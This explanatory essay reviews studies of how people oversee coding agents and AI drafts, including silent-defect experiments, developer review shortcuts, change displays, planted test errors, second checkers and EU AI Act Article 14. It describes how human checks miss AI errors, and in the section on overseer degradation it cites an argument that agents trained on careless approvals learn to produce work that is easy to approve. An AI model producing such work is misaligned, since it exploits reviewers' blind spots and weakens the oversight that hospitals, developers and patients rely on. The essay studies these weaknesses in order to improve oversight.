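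*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how 36 people who knew at least basic Python checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short tasks, such as adding up what members owed, and had to use the agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the other two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent for explanations or changes. They were warned at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

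Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The obvious defects are less informative, because participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in a task.

The rate varied widely between tasks. In the hardest one, the program had to merge overlapping classes held in the same room, but the agent's version also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 people fixed this defect. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, and nine of 12 people fixed the defect. With a different choice of defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

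The researchers also traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| What happened | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but without testing any particular requirement | 23 |
| Tested a requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
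| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People therefore noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%) and fixed 28 of those. Had they fixed everything they noticed, the share fixed would have risen only from 39% to 45%. Whether people type corrections themselves or ask the agent for them can have little effect on the 55% they missed, unless it also changes how closely they read.

### Busy without evaluating

Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight:

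- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- *Behavioral oversight* is what an observer could see them do, such as rereading the requirements, running the code or questioning the agent.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

In the billing task, a programmer could run the supplied example, ask the agent to check its code, and rerun the compulsory checks without finding the defect, because none of these steps has to involve a refund. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible, but it wouldn't expose the defect either. Entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the total is zero, would expose it.

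In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, which the behavioral measure counted as overseeing the agent. One participant mostly copied the task's instructions into a message and asked the agent to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide which cases mattered. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried it, and saw the code fail.

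In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI described the same habit in everyday work. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another would ask an agent to build something, try a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

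Asking reviewers how confident they are won't reveal that they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment, in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written statements about how a piece of code behaves. They were right about 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Adding explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit.

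Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful. Sixteen of Dissanayake's participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But they gave the rating afterwards, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. People also use the scale differently, so it is a poor way to compare reviewers.

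Time on task differed most clearly between success and failure among the measures the researchers recorded automatically. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so this doesn't show that longer checking would have caught more defects. People who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish success from failure.

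Data from eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch did little to distinguish success from failure. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes paused on fewer places per minute when they fixed the defect than when they didn't. But the 16 people with one success and one failure paused on more places per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements didn't differ reliably between success and failure.

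The finding about typing may matter most for editing by instruction. Reviewers who edit this way produce visible activity with each correction, and they or a manager reading the log might mistake it for close supervision. Direct editors at least have to look at the words they are changing, but that doesn't help with a sentence they never doubted. An instruction can also test the work. "Show me the total after a charge and an equal refund" would have exposed the billing defect, whereas "check your work" might not.

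### Skill, warnings and feedback

Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant (p = .041). Experience with AI agents had no detectable relationship with success. The beginners weren't correspondingly less confident.

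Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits the research on complacency, but only six people had the second sequence, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

A larger improvement came halfway through the experiment, after participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised more of the defects in the second half, but didn't check more often. Their tests also seemed better aimed, though that difference wasn't significant. Everyone saw their results, so the improvement might have come from practice instead. One participant also began to suspect "a trap in the questions", a suspicion less likely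 to arise in routine work.

The conditions also favored detection because two thirds of the agent's solutions had some kind of defect, and rare errors are easier to miss. The tasks were short too, whereas real software projects can have thousands of files.

No condition limited programmers to one way of correcting the code, so the 39% is not a detection rate for indirect editing, and the study can't show whether direct editing would have done better. No condition had programmers write the code by hand, either. A study comparing direct and indirect editing could include a group that does, to measure how many defects people introduce without an agent.

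It's also uncertain how well the results carry over to prose. A programmer can run the code and see a wrong total, while a doctor who doubts a fasting time in a draft has to look it up. Code that passes its checks can also falsely reassure a reviewer. Prose has no such checks, but fluent writing may have much the same effect.

### Shortcuts that developers take

The experiment used artificial tasks, but developers describe similar shortcuts in real work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan before the agent started, and into reviewing its work afterwards, but they rarely watched it work.

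When they reviewed the finished code, many relied on one or more of these shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One developer read the plan and the result but didn't care what happened in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
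- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

The Go example illustrates Bainbridge's point that someone who knows less than the machine can judge only whether its work looks acceptable.

Editing by instruction allows a shortcut much like the one with plans. A surgeon who has written "change six hours to two hours" knows what the system was supposed to do and may assume that it made that change and no others.

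Developers also said that each time they told the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts. Editing by hand could also be slow. One developer who wanted to make a change as small as a font size spent quite a while working out code that someone else had, in effect, written.

These interviews show that the shortcuts exist, but not how many errors they let through. Some developers also said they read and approved every line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Similarly, if a hospital system that drafts replies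 could also update patients' records, staff might review the replies carefully but approve the updates without looking closely.

Plans may still help prevent errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people use four oversight strategies to supervise agents operating live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, those strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening to the same extent. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgment.

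If this applies to editing, a precise instruction may prevent more errors than a careful recheck can fix. But all four strategies involved supervising an agent, so this study doesn't compare supervision with doing the work by hand either.

### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

So far the concern has been that people check badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that they also get worse at it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has roughly four steps:

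1. Agents produce more than people can properly check, so approval becomes routine.
2. Extended use of AI weakens people's skills and critical thinking.
3. People with weaker skills are worse at overseeing agents.
4. If companies train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals teach the agents to produce work that is easy to approve, which weakens oversight further.

Interviews and experiments, including those above, give reasonable support for Step 1. But a single-session experiment that shows people missing defects can't show that they used to catch more.

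Mitchell and colleagues support step 2 partly with measurements from two studies. An observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies reported a risk of lost skill after they had worked with AI. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. The first study can't easily rule out other causes because it was observational, and weaker connectivity during an easier task doesn't show a lasting loss of ability.

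The evidence for step 3 is mostly indirect. The results for beginners and advanced programmers suggest that skill helps people find defects, but they don't show that overseeing agents erodes that skill. If it did, experienced users of agents might miss more defects, but in Dissanayake's experiment they didn't. This is weak evidence against erosion, because the sample was small and experienced users may have started out as better programmers.

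Step 4 is an argument about what could happen. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential feedback loop, and they don't measure it.

They also answer three alternative views. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These differences might make adapting hard, but people may still be able to do it. Dissanayake's participants did much better after seeing their results, although reviewers at work seldom find out what they missed.

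Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that explanations can mislead people and that no interface eliminates fatigue. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report some support for this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

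Tools that look for errors themselves seem more promising than tools that only display the agent's work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real software bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that people had identified only after the code was merged into the project. A person would still have to separate the real bugs from any false alarms, and the test could include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

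The last alternative view is that human oversight will become unnecessary as researchers get better at alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences depends on the same human judgment they think is deteriorating. The dispute matters less to someone reviewing a letter to a patient, because even a well-aligned model can give an out-of-date fasting time.

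If Mitchell and colleagues are right about lost skill, direct editing might help reviewers keep slightly more of their skill, because they still word the corrections themselves. The difference would probably be small, since the cataract surgeons left most drafts unchanged even when they could edit by hand. A doctor who worked that way for a year would still write far less than before.

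## Designing the review step, with a worked comparison of effort and errors

In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers never noticed most of the silent defects that survived, and few survived because programmers couldn't fix them. A review of letters or reports could go differently, depending on how many errors the drafts contain and how many the corrections add. A short formula helps compare review designs before anyone builds them.

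Start with a batch of drafts that contains *m* errors. The reviewer notices a share *d* of them and corrects a share *c* of those as intended. That removes *m* × *d* × *c* errors and leaves *m*(1 − *dc*). Making the corrections also introduces *n* new errors. The reviewer catches and repairs a share *v* of these, which leaves *n*(1 − *v*). Together they give the number of errors left, *R*:

*R* = *m*(1 − *dc*) + *n*(1 − *v*)

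If a surgeon overlooks a wrong fasting time, *d* falls. If the surgeon notices it but leaves it unchanged, or gives an instruction that fails to correct it, *c* falls. The new errors include any mistaken changes the reviewer makes to correct sentences.

### Twenty errors, two workflows

Suppose, for illustration, that the drafts contain 20 errors. Reviewers who edit directly notice half, correct all of those, and add one error that they don't catch. Reviewers who instruct the AI also notice half, but 5% of their corrections fail and the AI's rewrites add four new errors.

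| | *d* | *c* | *n* | *v* | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct editing | 50% | 100% | 1 | 0% | 11 |
| Indirect editing, most new errors caught | 50% | 95% | 4 | 75% | 11.5 |
| Indirect editing, few new errors caught | 50% | 95% | 4 | 25% | 13.5 |
| Indirect editing, most new errors caught but fewer original ones noticed | 40% | 95% | 4 | 75% | 13.4 |

In every row, more than three quarters of the remaining errors were in the draft from the start, so *d*, the share of errors noticed, matters most. For an indirect editor who notices half the errors, raising *d* by ten percentage points would remove 1.9 errors, compared with 1 for the same increase in *c* and 0.4 for *v*.

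That order depends on the drafts having more errors than the corrections add. If a better model cut the errors in the drafts from 20 to two and the rewrites still added four, ten points of *v* would be worth about twice as much as ten points of *d*. This could happen with long documents, where DELEGATE-52 found heavy damage from rewriting, or when reviewers mostly ask for changes to style and length.

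A small change in how many errors the reviewer notices can reverse the ranking. With *v* at 75%, indirect editing leaves fewer errors than direct editing if its reviewer notices 53% of the original errors instead of 50%. With *v* at 25%, the reviewer must notice about 63%. If both kinds of reviewer notice exactly half, indirect editing leaves fewer errors only when *v* is above 87.5%, or when *v* is 75% and the rewrites add fewer than two errors. No study has measured *d* for both workflows, so the gap between 11 and 11.5 errors is not a good reason to choose direct editing.

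The estimate of four new errors may also be too high for short replies. At the cataract study's rates, correcting the ten noticed errors would take 26 instructions and produce about one failure, which the surgeon would probably catch. Hand editing would produce more errors by a simple count, with two or three slips for every ten corrections.

But those were minor slips of language. To measure harm, a hospital should count only errors that could mislead a patient, or weight each error by severity. If a misplaced comma counts for a hundredth of a wrong dose, the slips add almost nothing to the total.

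### What the extra minutes could buy

At the speeds Sharma and colleagues recorded, 144 answers take about 67 minutes to correct by direct editing and 111 minutes by instruction. If the 20 errors in the example are spread over those answers, direct editing reduces them by nine and takes about 7 minutes per error. Editing by instruction, with *v* at 75%, reduces them by 8.5 and takes about 13 minutes per error.

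The extra 44 minutes that indirect editing takes could instead go to a second reader. When the surgeons could edit by hand, they spent about 21 seconds on a draft they left unchanged. At that speed, a second reader would get through 127 of the 144 answers. If this reader found and fixed a third of the remaining errors in those answers, about eight errors would be left instead of 11. In the example, indirect editing leaves 10.5 even if the reviewer catches every new error.

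This comparison favors direct editing more than real practice might, because the surgeons would probably get faster at giving instructions. If giving instructions is also less tiring, a reviewer may notice more at the end of a long day, but nobody has tested this.

### Which quantity each design changes

| Measure | What it should improve | What it could make worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change display | *v* | *d*, if people stop reading unmarked text |
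| Approval of each change | *v* | Time |
| Edits confined to a selected passage | *n* | Consistency with the rest of the document |
| Hybrid editing | *c*, *n* and time | *v*, if people lose track of what the system changed |
| Writing one's own answer first | *d* | Time |
| Planted test errors | Knowledge of *d*, and perhaps *d* itself | *m*, if a planted error goes out |
| Independent second check | Everything still left | Time, and *d* if the first reviewer relies on it |

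### Change displays and the text they leave unmarked

If a change display raised *v* from 25% to 75%, it would remove two errors in the example. But if it also lowered the share of original errors that reviewers notice from 50% to 40%, it would add back 1.9 errors, nearly cancelling the gain.

Some loss is likely because a display marks only the differences between two versions, so an error that nobody has touched appears in the same plain type as a correct sentence. Color also draws attention to the changes, and a busy reviewer can easily feel finished after checking the last colored phrase. Rereading gives indirect editors a second chance to find errors they missed, but they lose it if they reread only the marked text.

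Translators, too, are drawn to marked text. *QE4PE* (2025) describes an experiment in which professional translators corrected machine translations by hand. Some of the translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong.

When English-to-Dutch translators saw highlights, their edits were 2.5 to 4.3 times as likely to fall inside the highlights as outside them. Edits by translators who saw no highlights were still 1.8 to 2.6 times as likely to fall in those same spots, so the highlights seem to have drawn only some of the edits. The English-to-Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less text overall than those without, while the English-to-Italian translators edited more than twice as much with highlights.

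The highlights in *QE4PE* marked suspected errors, whereas a change display marks new text, so the comparison is indirect. Only three translators per language worked with each kind of highlight. A proper test would plant errors in the unchanged part of a rewritten draft and compare reviewers with and without a change display.

Programmers have long reviewed code through displays of this kind, called diffs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers easily spot obvious errors in a diff, but that a change can break parts of the program the diff doesn't show. Unrelated changes in the same batch also make critical ones harder to find. This is a reason for a reviewer of text to ask for a new fasting time and a shorter letter in separate requests.

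The surgeons' software had a button that hid the marks. A simple precaution would be to keep them hidden until the reviewer has read the whole text once, then show them when the reviewer checks the rewrite.

### Approving changes one at a time

In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) present InkSync, an early editor built around changes that people can verify. The model proposes separate edits instead of returning a new version of the document. InkSync underlines each edit in the text and shows added and deleted words in color, and the author accepts or dismisses each one. It also warns when an edit adds new information and offers search queries for checking it. A separate audit view later traces all the text that came from the model.

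To test these safeguards, the researchers had 35 people adapt a travel company's sales email to an unfamiliar destination, such as Madagascar. They secretly told the model to include subtle factual errors in about half its replies. Participants did one email without warnings or search help and one with both, then audited an email from one of those tasks. The share of wrong edits that people stopped is a direct measure of *v*, so it can go straight into the example:

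| Safeguards | *v* | Errors left in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving or dismissing each edit | 23.4% | 13.6 |
| Adding warnings and search help | 43.5% | 12.8 |
| Adding a separate audit | 73% | 11.6 |

Requiring approval alone did little to prevent errors. People saw each wrong edit separately and had to click to accept it, yet they still accepted about three quarters of them. An approval button makes a change visible, but it doesn't give reviewers the facts they need to judge it, such as whether a zoo in Madagascar is still open.

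With verification, the share of wrong edits that people accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. The 44% reduction reported in the paper's introduction is the share of wrong edits that people stopped. Everyone seems to have done the tasks in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or growing suspicion.

These values of *v* are probably too low for most corrections. InkSync's errors were plausible facts about places the participants didn't know, whereas a surgeon who asks the system to delete the third sentence can see at once if it has deleted the second instead. The values are a better guide for cases where a reviewer asks a model to add something.

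In an earlier experiment with InkSync, major factual errors appeared in 14.8% of emails from people who could converse with the model, compared with 6% from those who edited by hand or with a simple text checker. But people who could converse with the model also added four or five personal recommendations per email, while the others added only one to three. The error rate per recommendation was about the same in both groups, so people may have introduced more errors with the model mainly because they added more recommendations.

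Checking facts is also slow. An InkSync verification took 44 seconds on average. If each of the 144 cataract answers contained three claims worth checking, verifying them all would take more than five hours, so a hospital would have to choose which claims to check.

### Confining an edit to one passage

Letting the system change only a selected passage reduces *n* without relying on anyone's attention. It also makes *v* easier to improve, because the reviewer has less new text to check.

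People seem to like working this way. *ABScribe* (Reza, Dushniku and colleagues, 2023) compared an editor that applied instructions to selected segments with an ordinary text editor that had a chat assistant beside it. The 12 writers reported a much lower workload with the segment editor. That editor also kept alternative versions side by side, which may explain some of the difference, and the researchers didn't count errors.

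The drawback is that a correct edit can leave the rest of the document out of date, which was the most common failure in Kikuta's tests. Software that locks everything outside the selection guarantees this failure whenever something outside it depends on the edit. For example, if a reviewer corrects the quantity on an invoice and the system can't update the total, a total that matched the old quantity is now wrong, so the lock has caused an error even though it prevents others.

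A better design might confine the edit to the selection, then list other passages that could need changing for the reviewer to approve separately. The list could miss something too, but it would at least direct the reviewer's attention to unchanged text.

### Mixing typing and instructions

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tested a hybrid in which the user corrects the wrong words inside the model's answer, deletes whatever depended on them, and lets the model continue from there. On logic puzzles, they measured something close to *c*, the share of flagged errors that the model corrected. When users gave feedback as messages, this share fell as the conversation grew longer. In later rounds, it was higher when users corrected the answer directly than when they sent messages.

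The puzzle results come from small, outdated models, and software simulated the human editor. In a separate study, 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper used the methods to correct AI summaries of papers they knew. On all five questions, including satisfaction and fatigue, they rated a free choice between direct edits and instructions highest and instructions alone lowest.

The cataract surgeons, by contrast, found instructions the least demanding method. The length of the text may explain some of this. Participants in the summary study complained that they had to wait for a whole new version after every instruction and that the model undid edits they had already accepted. The surgeons had only a few sentences to recheck. When editing directly, participants in the summary study also had a model that finished the text, which the surgeons didn't have.

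Participants in Choi and colleagues' study commonly restructured summaries by instruction first, then polished them by hand. That order also makes sense for avoiding errors, because no later rewrite can undo the reviewer's corrections. But the study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether the final summaries had fewer errors.

In the worked example, mixing the methods would leave about as many errors as direct editing alone. Suppose the reviewer types eight of the ten corrections and requests the other two, with the same error rates per correction as before and *v* at 75% for the rewrites. About 11.1 errors would remain. A hybrid could do better if reviewers used each method where it works best, but its main benefit would probably be less tedious work.

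A hybrid editor, which combines chat with direct editing, could also make changes harder to trace. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace asked museum visitors to write a short science fiction story, giving some a chat window and others a chat window with a shared editor. People with the editor reported more involvement, though with 23 participants the differences in ratings weren't significant. In a follow-up with an improved editor, people struggled to tell which edits the AI had made. A hybrid editor therefore needs to show which edits are the AI's and which are the reviewer's.

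### Helping reviewers notice more

The measures so far mainly affect introduced errors. Since *d* matters most when drafts have many errors, measures that help people doubt a sentence should do more good.

Reviewers could write their own answer before they see the draft, because an early proposal can shape how people judge a problem. At the surgeons' speeds, writing each answer and then reading a draft would take about 73 seconds, or nearly three hours for 144 answers, which removes any time saving. Writing down only the critical fact would take a few seconds. The evidence for answering first comes from flight planning and blood testing, so somebody should test it on AI text before a hospital relies on it.

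Highlighting suspect words also seems to help. In *QE4PE*, translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of the critical errors the researchers had planted. If that is a relative increase, it would raise *d* in the example from 50% to about 59%, and a direct editor would leave nearly two fewer errors. Most translators nevertheless thought the highlights hadn't helped them find anything. Some called them distracting, and on biomedical texts two thirds of those with highlights worked more slowly, at as little as half their usual speed.

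*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers against a full source document, against passages retrieved from it, or with a model-written explanation. Passages and explanations both made checking faster, but explanations also made people rely more on the answers and notice fewer wrong ones. Putting the hospital's own fasting guidance beside the draft should therefore be safer than having the model justify "six hours".

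*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that organises the evidence from coding agents' long jobs so that another model can point out decisions a person should verify. One of the paper's test sets contains changes that contradict a program's documentation but pass its existing tests, much like the silent billing defect. The tool improved the model's findings in most comparisons. But the benchmark scored models, so it doesn't show how much *d* would rise for the people reading those findings.

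### Planting errors to find out how many people miss

A hospital needs an estimate of *d* to use the formula. It can get one by planting errors in drafts and recording what share of them reviewers catch, but not from an edit log. If reviewers catch half the planted errors and correct ten real ones, the drafts probably contained about 20 real errors, of which about ten remain.

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Someone who reviews 40 drafts a day, with a planted error in one draft out of 20, would need ten five-day weeks to see 100 planted errors.

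The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones, which may not be true. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. It spread the errors evenly across categories, while real ones may cluster in the categories that reviewers find hardest. All the systems struggled with omissions. For example, no system flagged the removal of one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the researchers had reported every measure. A hospital that planted only wrong numbers would therefore learn little about whether its reviewers notice missing warnings.

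Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though the visual-search experiments that suggest this didn't involve reading. The software would have to stop every planted error from reaching a patient, including those the reviewer approves. It should tell reviewers which ones they missed, since they get little feedback in routine work.

### A second check that doesn't repeat the first

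If a second checker catches a share *s* of the errors left by either workflow, the number remaining falls from *R* to *R*(1 − *s*). The InkSync audit gives a rough value for *s*. It raised the share of wrong edits stopped or detected from 43.5% to 73%, so it caught about half of the wrong edits the author had missed. A check that effective would reduce the 11 errors left after direct editing to between five and six. Second readers in practice may catch fewer, because the InkSync auditors were told to judge every piece of AI text and knew that some of it was wrong.

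A model can do the second check with less human effort. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI papers. It did best on mathematical mistakes (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%) and ordinary text (55.9%). People examined 316 problems it had flagged in other papers and judged 83.2% of them genuine. A reviewer who accepted every flag would therefore change something that was already correct for about one flag in six, which adds to *n*.

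Adding a checker from another company doesn't remove the gap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) combined reviews from different models, which together matched only 56.7% of the planted errors. Current models may do better. *s* concerns only the errors that the person missed, so it can differ from the checker's overall detection rate. If the person and the model find the same errors, the second check catches nothing new. A hospital could measure the overlap by testing both on the same planted errors.

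Checking everything twice may cost too much. Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or patient counsellors could check AI answers first and pass high-risk or ambiguous ones to a doctor. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out a rule for choosing which drafts to send to an expensive reviewer. If the aim is to miss as few needed edits as possible within a budget, the best rule is to send a draft when

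chance of an edit > *α* + *β* × cost of the review

*α* is the minimum chance of an edit that applies to every draft, and *β* raises that minimum for each second the draft takes to review. With *α* at 2% and *β* at 0.1% per second, a reply that takes 30 seconds to review goes to the doctor only if the chance of an edit is above 5%, and a letter that takes five minutes goes only if it is above 32%.

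The rule treats all edits as equally valuable, so it could skip a long letter about stopping blood thinners and select a short one with clumsy wording for review. A hospital would need the rule to account for the likely harm from uncorrected errors. The method also learns from reviewers' edits, so if doctors habitually let a certain error through, the system would learn that drafts containing it don't need review. Checking a random sample of skipped drafts would help expose this.

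### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

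The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that drafts replies to patients falls under Article 14 only if it counts as high-risk, which depends largely on its intended purpose.

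Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require either direct or indirect editing. A provider could meet the requirement about automation bias partly through training, but experiments have found that instructions don't prevent the bias. Testing the people who oversee a system with planted errors would give much better evidence that they can catch its mistakes.
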